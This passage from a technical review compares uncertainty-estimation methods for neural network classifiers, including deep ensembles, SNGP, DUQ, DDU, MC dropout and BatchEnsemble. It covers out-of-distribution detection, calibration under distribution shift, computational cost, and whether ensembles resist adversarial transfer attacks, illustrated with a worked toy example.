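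All the methods did much worse on a test with bacterial DNA. The networks learned ten classes of bacteria and had to flag sequences from sixty classes discovered later. In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.640 for an ordinary network, 0.641 for MC dropout, 0.671 for an ensemble of ten networks, 0.672 for SNGP and 0.687 for an ensemble of ten SNGP networks. An AUROC of 0.67 means that a sequence from an unknown class gets a higher uncertainty score than one from a known class only about two times in three. This is a serious limit, because Liu and colleagues estimate that 60–80% of the sequences in real samples come from unknown classes.

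On both the CLINC and DNA tasks, a single SNGP network detected out-of-distribution inputs as well as an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. But the ensembles classified in-distribution inputs more accurately, scoring 97.5% against SNGP's 96.6% on CLINC and 87.2% against 85.7% on DNA.

### ImageNet and pretrained networks

There is less evidence from larger images. Liu and colleagues trained SNGP on ImageNet but measured only its accuracy and calibration there. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* tested OOD detection on ImageNet, and its ensembles had three networks each. The OOD images came from ImageNet-O, a collection of images of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes. Its creators kept only images that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to one of those classes.

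| AUROC, ImageNet against ImageNet-O | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50-2 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 0.507 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| DDU | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.517 |
| Three networks, predictive entropy | 0.512 | 0.518 | 0.519 |
| Three networks, mutual information | 0.555 | 0.580 | 0.566 |

Most of these scores are close to chance, partly because the dataset was designed to contain images to which a network wrongly assigns high confidence. It is therefore a poor guide to how often such images occur, but a good test of whether a method adds information beyond confidence. Averaging three networks and taking the entropy added almost nothing. Mutual information added a little on every architecture, unlike on CIFAR-10, presumably because the networks can each be confident about one of these images and still disagree.

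DDU did best on the two residual networks and fell almost to chance on VGG-16, an older network that had neither residual connections nor, in this experiment, spectral normalisation. This agrees with the argument that distance in feature space is useful only if the features separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

Pretraining may be a more effective way to get such features. The best detector in the study by Postels and colleagues was DCU, which first trains a network to tell individual images apart, then teaches it the classes, and finally fits a Gaussian to each class as DDU does. When trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.992 on SVHN and 0.921 on CIFAR-100, far ahead of everything else they tried. But DCU also used much more data augmentation and a longer training schedule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

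However, near-OOD detection still appears to be hard, even for large pretrained models. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the CLIP-based detector from 2026 scored 0.918, while five Wide ResNets had reached 0.921 in 2021, though the set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison.

### Calibration when the images change

A detector only has to rank inputs. A user may also want the confidence to be right as a number, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. A model with this property is calibrated. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N predictions into groups $B_s$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

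$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_s) - \mathrm{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

If a tenth of the predictions have 90% confidence but are right only 70% of the time, and confidence matches accuracy for the rest, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured how calibration changes when CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images are distorted but their classes stay the same. It applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. The methods tested included MC dropout, ensembles of ten networks, variational inference and temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant fitted on validation images.

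Most methods had a low ECE on clean or slightly distorted images. All of them got worse as the distortion grew, but ensembles stayed the best calibrated and the most accurate. Increasing the ensemble to 50 networks helped, but five gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but poorly on heavily distorted ones, because a constant fitted to clean data need not suit other data. Good calibration on ordinary test images is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave after deployment.

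Ensembles did not perform best on every test. On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but gave the best probability estimates when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted. Ovadia and colleagues also found that temperature scaling produced the highest entropy on images of house numbers. That result alone does not show good OOD detection, because a detector needs entropy to differ between familiar and unfamiliar images. Temperature scaling softens every prediction by the same constant, so it raises the entropy of familiar images too.

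DUQ and SNGP appeared a year later. The table below combines later results on distorted CIFAR images. The ECE figures come from the 2022 version of the SNGP paper, and the AUROC figures come from Postels and colleagues, who asked whether uncertainty separates a model's wrong predictions from its right ones.

| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | ECE, CIFAR-100 | AUROC for errors, CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | AUROC for errors, CIFAR-100 |
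|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.153 | 0.258 | 0.782 | 0.762 |
| MC dropout | 0.099 | 0.136 | 0.866 | 0.818 |
| Ensemble | 0.092 | 0.146 | 0.850 | 0.824 |
| SNGP | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.833 | 0.788 |
| DUQ | – | – | 0.773 | Did not converge |
| DDU | – | – | 0.673 | 0.635 |

Postels and colleagues use "calibration" to mean how well a model's uncertainty separates errors from correct answers, which differs from ECE. A model that gives every prediction 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence cannot separate errors from correct answers. This is probably why SNGP has by far the lowest ECE on distorted CIFAR-100 but still trails MC dropout and the ensemble at finding errors. They chose this measure because DUQ's kernel values and DDU's densities are not probabilities and have no meaningful ECE.

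On the measure used by Postels and colleagues, SNGP was the only single-pass method that clearly beat ordinary softmax entropy on both datasets, while DDU did much worse than that baseline. They argue that an image's position in feature space depends on many properties that don't affect whether the predicted class is right. For example, a heavily blurred dog may be far from every training image and still be recognisable as a dog.

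They also tested the methods on semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. In a driving simulator, they lowered the sun from midday to below the horizon and added rain. Ensembles separated wrong pixels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.863, softmax entropy with 0.854, SNGP with 0.853 and MC dropout with 0.843. DDU scored 0.467, so it tended to be slightly more certain about wrong pixels than right ones. They describe SNGP as consistently better than softmax entropy, but it scored marginally lower here. The ensemble's lead is much smaller than on the distorted CIFAR images.

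DUQ has a more basic problem when there are many classes. Both Postels and colleagues and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* report that it failed to converge on CIFAR-100. Postels and colleagues blame the centroids, which become noisy when each class has few images. A batch of 128 images would contain only about one per class. Liu and colleagues did train DUQ on CIFAR-100 in 2020, reaching 78.5% accuracy against 79.8% for an ordinary network, but its ECE on distorted images was worse, at 0.281 against 0.239.

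Postels and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation does not consistently improve uncertainty estimates. This challenges the theory behind these methods, under which stronger regularisation should help by better preserving distances. They trained networks on MNIST with different regularisation strengths and rotated the digits by up to 180 degrees. The correlation between regularisation strength and their calibration measure was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.30 for DDU and 0.58 for SNGP. They found no strong link between regularisation strength and OOD detection. They hypothesise that the regularisation preserves distances between pixel values, and that these distances mean little for images.

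### When only one false alarm in a hundred is acceptable

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no one would use. Suppose 5% of ordinary images get higher uncertainty scores than every OOD image, and the other 95% get lower scores than every OOD image. The AUROC is 0.95, which would be respectable in any of the tables above. But a user who can accept false alarms on only 1% of ordinary images will catch no OOD images, because any threshold low enough to flag an OOD image also flags that 5%.

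Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, tested ensembles of five networks with dropout active in each, using mutual information as the score. They trained the ensembles on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and 200 classes of ImageNet, and measured only the part of the ROC curve with a false positive rate below 1%. In that range, the ensembles were often close to random guessing and did not reliably detect even images of pure Gaussian noise.

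Their metric rescales the area so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a is the largest acceptable false positive rate and A is the area under the curve up to a, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{A - a^2/2}{a - a^2/2}\right)$$

When a is 0.01, averaging over the allowed range, a detector with a value of 0.5 catches about 0.5% of OOD inputs, and one with a value of 0.75 catches about 50%.

Everett and colleagues raised the metric from near 0.5 to at least 0.75 with a new training method that needs no OOD data. For each training image, they take a small step in pixel space in the direction that changes mutual information fastest, then reward the ensemble for raising its mutual information in proportion to the size of the step. Like DUQ and SNGP, the method is meant to make uncertainty grow with distance from the training images, but it acts directly on the ensemble's disagreement. It lowered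 accuracy by up to 2 percentage points on most datasets, by 5 on CIFAR-10 and by 7 on the ImageNet subset.

These ensembles trained for only ten epochs, compared with the 75 that van Amersfoort and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and longer training might have made them less uncertain about ordinary images. The experiment also did not test SNGP, DUQ or DDU. However, the other comparisons report only AUROC or AUPR, so they provide no evidence that those methods avoid the problem.

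### Whether uncertainty is the right signal

The results for DDU give some empirical support to Li and colleagues' objection that uncertainty about the label is the wrong signal for OOD detection. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* also treats distorted CIFAR-10 images as OOD and counts it as a success when DDU flags them. Postels and colleagues count it as a failure when a method is uncertain about a distorted image that the network classified correctly, so the same high uncertainty score on such an image would be right in one study and wrong in the other. Postels and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they note that a detector can solve OOD detection without using the classifier's predictions, whereas calibration depends on them.

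The objection also applies to feature distance, because the features come from the same classifier. The near-chance scores on ImageNet-O show how badly detection can fail when unfamiliar objects have the features of familiar ones.

Another option is to train a generative model, which learns what the training images look like and can estimate how probable a new one is. This has not clearly improved detection. Van Amersfoort and colleagues cite earlier work in which an image's probability alone was a poor OOD score. A refined version, which compares two such probabilities, scored 0.994 on clothing against digits, far above DUQ's 0.955. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN it scored 0.930, between DUQ and five ordinary networks. A generative model also does not show whether the classifier's answer for a familiar image is reliable.

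The objection matters less if the goal is to avoid wrong answers, whatever their cause. A classifier of cats and dogs is wrong when it calls a cat a dog, and also when it gives either label to an airplane. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested methods against this goal by mixing familiar and OOD images, rejecting the most uncertain ones and measuring accuracy on the rest, with every answer to an OOD image counted as wrong. With the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets combined, even a perfect classifier would reach only 28% accuracy if it rejected nothing. As more images were rejected, accuracy rose at nearly the same rate for DUQ and the five-network ensemble. On clothing and digits, DUQ did better, although the ensemble classified clothing more accurately (93.6% against 92.4%).

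## What does an ensemble add that one network cannot?

Most tests in which ensembles did better compared them with a single network of the same architecture. An ensemble of five has five times as many weights, and a single network with more weights would usually do better too. A test of whether ensembles offer anything that a larger network doesn't needs to compare them with a single network large enough to match their accuracy.

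### One larger network

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles with single networks. They agree that an ensemble beats its members, but question the usual explanation of why it also performs better on unfamiliar data. According to that explanation, independently trained members disagree more when the data change, and their disagreement contains information that no single network has.

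One study trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, five times each, and combined the copies into ensembles of four or five. It compared these with 137 single CIFAR-10 networks and 78 single ImageNet networks. The unfamiliar data were other pictures of the same classes. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 were collected by repeating the original procedures, CINIC-10 fills CIFAR-10's classes with images from ImageNet, and two other sets add noise, blur and other corruptions.

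To separate disagreement from the members' own uncertainty, Abe and colleagues used a quadratic measure of uncertainty in place of entropy:

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_{c} p(c)^2$$

It is zero for a certain prediction and largest for a uniform one. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m) + \mathrm{Var}$$

where Var is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each has an uncertainty of 0.18. The average prediction has an uncertainty of 0.5, and the remaining 0.32 is variance.

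The variance was higher on the shifted images, as earlier work had found. But shifted images are harder, so each network is less sure about them on its own. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain on average. The variance was then nearly the same for both, and the remaining differences were either a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

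This matters for detection because of how the two parts combine. Write u for the members' average uncertainty and v for their variance. The best possible detector that sees both ranks inputs by the ratio

$$\frac{p(u, v \mid \text{OOD})}{p(u, v \mid \text{familiar})} = \frac{p(u \mid \text{OOD})}{p(u \mid \text{familiar})} \times \frac{p(v \mid u, \text{OOD})}{p(v \mid u, \text{familiar})}$$

If the last factor is 1, as the experiment suggests for these datasets, the variance adds nothing once u is known.

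The variance does measure how much averaging improves the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. An ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average score by exactly Var. In the example above, if the first class is correct, the members score 0.02 and 1.62, which average to 0.82. The combined prediction scores 0.5, which is 0.32 lower.

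Abe and colleagues then tested whether a larger network improves on the same images as an ensemble does. An ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single wider network both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. Their per-image improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is inevitable, because an image that the ResNet-18 got badly wrong leaves both with more room to improve. The control is more convincing, because it showed that the correlation was about as high as one would expect between two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks.

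Abe and colleagues last tested robustness to shifted data. Among single networks, accuracy on shifted images rises roughly linearly with accuracy on ordinary images. A model is "effectively robust" if it does better on shifted data than this line predicts. They fitted separate lines to single networks and to ensembles, and the coefficients differed by at most 1%. They also found no advantage for ensembles in negative log-likelihood, Brier score or a squared version of calibration error. MC dropout and ensembles of mixed architectures did no better.

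This is compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that ensembles stay more accurate on distorted images, since the ensembles were also more accurate on ordinary ones. The comparison is less clear for expected calibration error (ECE), the calibration measure in that study. A single network's ECE on ordinary images hardly predicts its ECE on shifted images, so there is no trend line to compare ensembles with.

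### Where the argument stops

All the shifted images in these tests belong to familiar classes, so the results are little evidence of how a CIFAR-10 network would handle a house number. Disagreement may add more on such unfamiliar inputs. On ImageNet-O, mutual information separated unfamiliar objects from familiar ones slightly better than predictive entropy, so the members' disagreement contained information that the averaged prediction lacked. Fort and colleagues measured large disagreement on house numbers, but this is weaker evidence because they did not control for how uncertain each member was on its own.

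The result also covers only deep ensembles as researchers now train them. Abe and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference does give higher variance on OOD data, even after controlling for observation noise. They conclude that one should not treat ensemble members as true samples from the posterior. A better approximation of the posterior might therefore provide the extra signal that ordinary ensembles seem to lack.

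They still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a given network. Finding a single network that matches an ensemble is not always easy, and which option is more efficient depends on the computing budget. They report no further reason to prefer an ensemble over a single network of equal accuracy.

### Ensembles of very wide models

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this claim for a simpler kind of model. A random-feature model resembles a network with one hidden layer whose D hidden units keep their random starting weights. Training adjusts only the output weights $\theta_i$:

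$$h(x) = \frac{\theta_1\,\phi(\omega_1, x) + \dots + \theta_D\,\phi(\omega_D, x)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

Here $\phi$ is the response of a hidden unit with random weights $\omega_i$. With more units than training examples, many choices of output weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the smallest of them.

The theorem says that the average of infinitely many such models, each with its own random units, is identical at every input to one model with infinitely many units:

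$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\big] = h_\infty(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1} y$$

where y lists the training targets, **k**(x) the kernel values between x and the training examples, and K the kernel values among the training examples. Averaging models of finite width gives nothing that greater width would not give.

The main condition is that each model has more hidden units than there are training examples. With fewer units, averaging itself has a smoothing effect, which is why ensembles of small models can gain so much. The proof also requires K to be invertible, the random features not to be heavy-tailed, and the feature matrix to have full rank. ReLU units can violate the rank condition, but arbitrarily close approximations to them satisfy it. The equality is exact only without a penalty on large weights. With a small penalty λ, the gap between the two predictions is at most proportional to λ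 within any bounded region.

Since real ensembles are finite, Dern and colleagues also compared M models of D units each with one model of MD units. The two had similar errors in both theory and experiments. An ensemble of small neural networks predicting Californian house prices also did about as well as one larger network with the same total number of weights.

The theorem changes what disagreement means. Since the average model is the infinitely wide one, the variance among members equals the expected squared distance between a member and that model:

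$$\mathrm{Var}\big[h(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\big]$$

It measures how much the prediction would change if the model had more units. For one special case, in which the features behave like independent Gaussians, Dern and colleagues recover the usual interpretation:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[h(x)\big] = r(x)^2\,\frac{\|h_\infty\|^2}{D - N - 1}$$

where N is the number of training examples and r(x)² is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, which is large far from the data. With more realistic features, the variance can depend on x in other ways. In an experiment with ReLU features and six training points, it differed considerably from the Gaussian process variance.

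The theorem does not directly cover deep ensembles, because real networks learn their hidden features. It also concerns regression, where a single wide model can match the ensemble's average but returns only one number, so the user has no uncertainty score to threshold. A classifier's probabilities express some uncertainty, so in classification a larger single network can replace more of what an ensemble provides.

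### When the members stop disagreeing

In the Gaussian formula, disagreement shrinks as the models get wider. With six training points, going from 200 units to 400 raises the denominator from 193 to 393, which roughly halves the variance at every input, including those far from the data. If something similar happens in deep networks, an ensemble of better networks could give a weaker uncertainty signal.

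In a short online note, Andreas (2021) hypothesized that an ensemble's mutual information depends on the model and is not generally useful for OOD detection. If each member learns to give an unfamiliar input nearly equal probabilities for all classes, which the argument behind SNGP treats as ideal, the members agree and mutual information is close to zero where it should be high. This could happen, for instance, if the members had seen OOD data in training.

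A related problem, epistemic uncertainty collapse, is easiest to see when each member is itself an ensemble. Four networks that predict (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a mutual information of 0.368 nats. If we group them into two ensembles that each average to (0.5, 0.5), the mutual information between the ensembles is zero, although the four networks have not changed.

This happens more generally because each average settles towards the same value as the ensembles grow. The disagreement does not disappear, but it moves inside the ensembles:

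$$MI_{\text{all networks}} = MI_{\text{between ensembles}} + MI_{\text{within ensembles}}$$

The entropy of the overall average stays the same, so a detector that uses predictive entropy is unaffected.

In a toy regression, each model is an ensemble of small networks, each with 64 hidden units, trained on four noisy points from a sine curve. As the number of networks per ensemble rises from 1 to 64, the predictions of ten such ensembles come to agree closely, even between and beyond the training points. This is expected, because the average of 64 independent networks has one eighth the standard deviation of a single network. The agreement comes from averaging, so it is not evidence that the predictions are right.

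The effect on detection is smaller. When 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 were split into larger and larger groups, the AUROC of mutual information on SVHN declined slowly, within a range of roughly 0.97 to 0.985, but enough that mutual information no longer beat simpler scores. Some of this decline may come from having fewer groups to compare, since only two remained at the largest group size.

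Wide networks may behave like ensembles of this kind, because every layer averages over many units. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on MNIST digits, making each hidden layer 128 times wider reduced mean mutual information, a measure of disagreement between members, from 0.040 to 0.010 on digits and from 0.228 to 0.110 on unfamiliar images of clothing. A threshold carried over from the narrow networks would therefore flag far fewer inputs. Detection still improved slightly, from an AUROC of 0.824 to 0.848, because disagreement fell proportionally more on the digits than on the clothing. Fellaji and Pennerath had reported the same pattern earlier, but they found that detection got worse for networks of this type trained on CIFAR-10.

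If wide networks contain hidden ensembles, we should be able to extract them. Training ten masks to switch off different parts of one wide MNIST network while keeping its accuracy produced ten sub-networks that disagreed. Their mean mutual information on images of clothing was 0.086, compared with 0.114 for ten separately trained networks of the same width. However, the extracted ensemble's predictive entropy was no better at detecting clothing than the softmax entropy of one intact wide network, with AUROCs of 0.838 and 0.843 respectively.

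The theory of infinitely wide networks may explain this collapse, since training can lead such networks to the same function from any random start. Strictly, this happens only if the networks' initial outputs are zero. Otherwise, each network retains part of its random starting function on inputs far from the training data, so the members still disagree there. The link between width and collapse is therefore plausible but unproven for the networks people use.

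### What the extra networks cost

In the 2020 SNGP paper, Liu and colleagues measured how long each method takes to process one CIFAR-10 image. Van Amersfoort and colleagues reported how much computation it takes to train DUQ.

| Method | Milliseconds per image | Relative to one network | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 3.9 | 1.0 | One run |
| SNGP | 6.3 | 1.6 | One run |
| DUQ | 8.7 | 2.2 | One run, but an epoch costs about as much as for five ordinary networks |
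| MC dropout, ten passes | 27.1 | 6.9 | One run |
| Ten networks | 38.1 | 9.8 | Ten runs |

Training DUQ takes a lot of computation because the training algorithm has to differentiate the gradient inside the gradient penalty. Compared with an ensemble of five, DUQ saves time and memory after training but saves little during it. SNGP needs little computation at either stage. MC dropout needs only one training run and one set of weights, but its ten passes take most of the time that running ten networks would.

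Ten networks can run on separate processors at the same time, which shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation. Using five networks would halve the computation, and Ovadia and colleagues found that five gave most of the benefit. The extra computation may be acceptable for a small classifier, but for a very large model even a second training run may be infeasible.

### Can one imitate an ensemble cheaply?

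BatchEnsemble tries to fit several members into one network. All members share a weight matrix W, and member i multiplies it, entry by entry, by a matrix built from two short learned vectors:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights. A four-member BatchEnsemble needs 266,240, which is 1.6% more than one network, and computes all the members' predictions in one batched pass.

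In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared BatchEnsemble with the methods it is meant to replace. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and repeated each experiment five times.

| Method | ECE on CIFAR-10 | AUROC on SVHN | Members' disagreement on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.034 | 0.893 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.888 | 0.010 |
| MC dropout | 0.021 | 0.884 | 0.122 |
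| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.924 | 0.277 |

The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mutual information defined earlier. BatchEnsemble's members make nearly the same predictions, and the ensemble performs like a single network. In a smaller test on MNIST, its members had almost identical weights and made almost identical predictions, even on unfamiliar images.

Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that the weights BatchEnsemble can reach are a vanishingly small part of those available to separate networks. This explains little by itself, because a small set of weights can still produce very different functions. The measured agreement is better evidence, but it comes from networks trained for only 75 epochs. The original BatchEnsemble work used larger networks, trained them for 250 to 375 epochs, and reported better results. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of that difference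 to network size, but they did not repeat the original experiments.

MC dropout's members disagreed twelve times as much as BatchEnsemble's on images of house numbers, yet MC dropout detected those images no better than one network did. Disagreement helps only if it separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than ordinary confidence does.

A last-layer ensemble shares even more. It trains one network, freezes it, and attaches many separate output layers, or heads, to its features. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, found that these heads tend to converge on the same function. Forcing their weights to point in different directions helped only partly, since different weights can produce the same predictions. They therefore gave each head a small hidden layer and penalised correlations between the activations of these layers:

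$$\Omega = \frac{1}{KD}\left\|\frac{1}{N} Z^\top Z - I\right\|_F^2$$

where Z contains the centred activations of all K heads, with D values per head, on N images. The penalty is zero when every activation has a variance of 1 and none is correlated with any other.

On a small convolutional network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, the penalty raised the variance of ten heads' predictions from 0.00005 to 0.0093, compared with 0.0221 for ten separate networks. The expected calibration error fell from 0.135 to 0.090, compared with 0.035 for the separate networks. But detection got worse, with the AUROC falling from 0.644 to 0.591 on the five held-out classes and from 0.679 to 0.605 on images of house numbers.

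With better features the penalty did help. Gillis and colleagues repeated the test with 32 heads on a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10:

| Score on the same ResNet-18 | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with different weight directions | 0.843 | 0.892 |
| Heads with the covariance penalty | 0.858 | 0.912 |
| Largest softmax probability, no extra heads | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| Distance to the nearest training features | 0.887 | 0.934 |

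The penalised heads are the best last-layer ensemble, but they only match the network's ordinary softmax confidence, and a simple distance score beats both. A stronger penalty made the heads disagree even more but reduced the AUROC to 0.765 and 0.833. Gillis and colleagues do not present the method as the best detector. Its main benefit on this network is better calibration, with the ECE falling from 0.044 to 0.008.

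*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) improves detection by building an ensemble from one trained network. Each member starts as a copy of the network with a random change to one hidden layer. The method then refits the next layer by least squares so that its output on a sample of training images stays as close as possible to the original. The members agree on images similar to the training data but can differ on others.

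On CIFAR-10, these members reached an AUROC of 0.916 on near-OOD and 0.951 on far-OOD images, slightly ahead of five separately trained networks at 0.911 and 0.946. Quint also tested SWAG, which scored 0.900 and 0.942. This small gap is consistent with Fort and colleagues' measurements, which suggested that SWAG would detect somewhat less well than an ensemble. The separate networks were the most accurate classifiers, at 96.6% against 95.6% for the corrected copies.

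Training the ResNet-18 took 8,010 seconds and building the copies added at most about 100, whereas training 50 separate networks would take about 400,500 seconds. At test time the copies are no faster, because every member still has to process the image. With equal numbers of members, the two methods took 7.53 and 7.26 milliseconds per image.

The corrected copies seem to work because they respond to distance from the training data. Quint bounds how far a member can depart from the original network, and the bound loosens as a quantity called leverage grows:

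$$\text{leverage}(x) = y(x)^\top\,(Y^\top Y + \lambda I)^{-1}\,y(x)$$

where y(x) holds the features that enter the refitted layer and Y holds the same features for the sample of training images. The variance in SNGP's output layer has almost the same form, except that SNGP also weights each training image by how uncertain its prediction was. So this ensemble owes its signal to much the same geometry as a single-pass method.

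Even with a looser bound, the members sometimes fail to disagree. When Quint predicted the motion of simulated robots, the method was the best of six at recognising unfamiliar movements in nine of eleven simulations. In separate runs, its AUROC for a humanoid robot was 0.343, so it was usually more certain about unfamiliar movements than familiar ones. On ImageNet, with a large pretrained network, it scored 0.765 on near-OOD and 0.879 on far-OOD images. Softmax confidence scored 0.735 and 0.860, and a distance score on the network's final features reached 0.788 and 0.926.

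### Ensembles of SNGP networks

Training several SNGP networks and averaging their predictions combines the two approaches. Liu and colleagues expected the benefits to add up, because ensembling adds uncertainty mainly near the decision boundary, which separately trained networks place differently. SNGP's distance awareness adds uncertainty far from the data, where ordinary networks may all be confident.

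The AUROCs in their 2022 paper fit this account fairly well. The table shows how much each change added.

| Change | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one ordinary network to ten | +0.001 | +0.013 | +0.021 | +0.019 |
| From one ordinary network to one SNGP network | +0.014 | +0.047 | +0.009 | +0.003 |
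| From one SNGP network to ten | +0.007 | −0.008 | +0.018 | +0.021 |

Ensembling helped most on near-OOD images, by about 0.02 whether or not the members were SNGP networks. SNGP helped most on house numbers. This pattern supports the explanation only if near-OOD images tend to lie close to decision boundaries. That is plausible for a pickup truck shown to a classifier of cars and trucks, but the experiment did not measure it.

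On bacterial DNA, the benefits of ensembling and SNGP overlapped. The improvement over one ordinary network was 0.031 for ten ordinary networks, 0.032 for one SNGP network, and only 0.047 for ten SNGP networks. At the speeds measured on CIFAR-10, running ten SNGP networks one after another would take about 63 milliseconds per image, sixteen times as long as one ordinary network.

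## Is a model with one decision boundary easier to attack than one with many?

Penrod and colleagues suggest why an ensemble might resist attacks that fool a single network. The training data determine a classifier's decision boundary near the data manifold, where natural images supposedly lie, but barely constrain it elsewhere, so independently trained members can have very different boundaries away from the manifold. A change that pushes an image off the manifold may therefore cross one member's boundary but not the others'. DUQ has only one boundary, so an attack succeeds once it crosses that boundary.

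Unlike Abe and colleagues, they take this as evidence that diversity among members matters. The mechanism is plausible, but "many boundaries" is a misleading description of an ensemble. Averaging the members' predictions gives one prediction for each input, so the attacker has only one boundary to cross. Adding members helps only if it moves that boundary further from the image.

### Half moons, a line and handwritten digits

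Penrod and colleagues tested all five methods and a Bayesian neural network on three datasets. On two of them, half moons and MNIST digits, they used transfer attacks, which they computed on substitute networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual multi-step gradient attack.

Half moons is the dataset of two interlocking crescents that van Amersfoort and colleagues also used for DUQ. Under attack, DUQ classified 31% of the points correctly and the other five models between 36% and 40%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. The ensemble (39.6%) did no better than the substitute that imitated it (39.7%).

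The ensemble gained nothing here because the crescents vary in both directions of the plane. Its members had no direction in which they could differ without fitting the training data worse, so they all learned much the same simple boundary. For the same reason, the ensemble, MC dropout, SWAG and the Bayesian network were poor at detecting out-of-distribution clusters. DUQ and SNGP, by contrast, were uncertain everywhere outside the crescents.

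The third dataset has clusters of points along a straight line in a plane, which imitates a low-dimensional surface in a larger space. The members of a 20-network ensemble separated the clusters on the line, but their boundaries ran at different angles above and below it, so the ensemble's uncertainty rose in every direction away from the line. Uncertainty rose in the same way for DUQ and SNGP. SWAG, MC dropout and the Bayesian network showed the same pattern more weakly, and their results varied between runs. Two MC dropout models that differed only in their random seed had clearly different boundaries.

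Penrod and colleagues measured robustness on this dataset by shifting the points either along the line or at right angles to it. Shifts along the line hurt all the models about equally, while shifts at right angles produced differences between the models much like those produced by the attacks on digits.

The most useful uncertainty measure also depended on the data. On half moons, expected entropy was highest between the crescents, where adversarial points end up, and average pairwise KL was highest away from the data, where the OOD clusters were. Predictive entropy rose in both regions. On the line, KL and predictive entropy were generally better for detecting adversarial and OOD points, since both kinds of points tend to lie off the line.

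For images, the paper recommends KL for adversarial examples and expected entropy for OOD inputs, which it describes as lying on the manifold. This fits poorly with its explanation that both kinds of input leave the manifold. Its conclusion that detection on image data is "generally assured" is too strong, because the evidence consists of uncertainty levels and maps, without a detection score such as AUROC.

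### Five boundaries and their average

A small example shows what averaging can and cannot do. Five classifiers each give a point (x, y) the score x + t·y, where t is 3, −2, 1, −1 and 4 respectively, and predict class A if the score is positive. All the training data have y = 0, so the value of t does not affect how well a classifier fits them. The average of the five scores is x + y.

An attacker starts from the point (1, 0), which belongs to class A. The distance to a boundary with slope t is

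$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + t^2}}$$

| Classifier | Distance from (1, 0) to its boundary | Score at (0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| t = 3 | 0.32 | −1 |
| t = −2 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| t = 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| t = −1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| t = 4 | 0.24 | −1.5 |
| Average of the five | 0.71 | 0 |

An attacker who knows only the classifier with t = 3 moves the point to (0.9, −0.3), which is on that classifier's boundary. The averaged score there is still 0.6, so the attack fails against the ensemble. Penrod and colleagues describe this effect. An attacker who knows all five classifiers moves the point just past (0.5, −0.5), which takes a change of 0.71, more than twice as large as the first attacker's.

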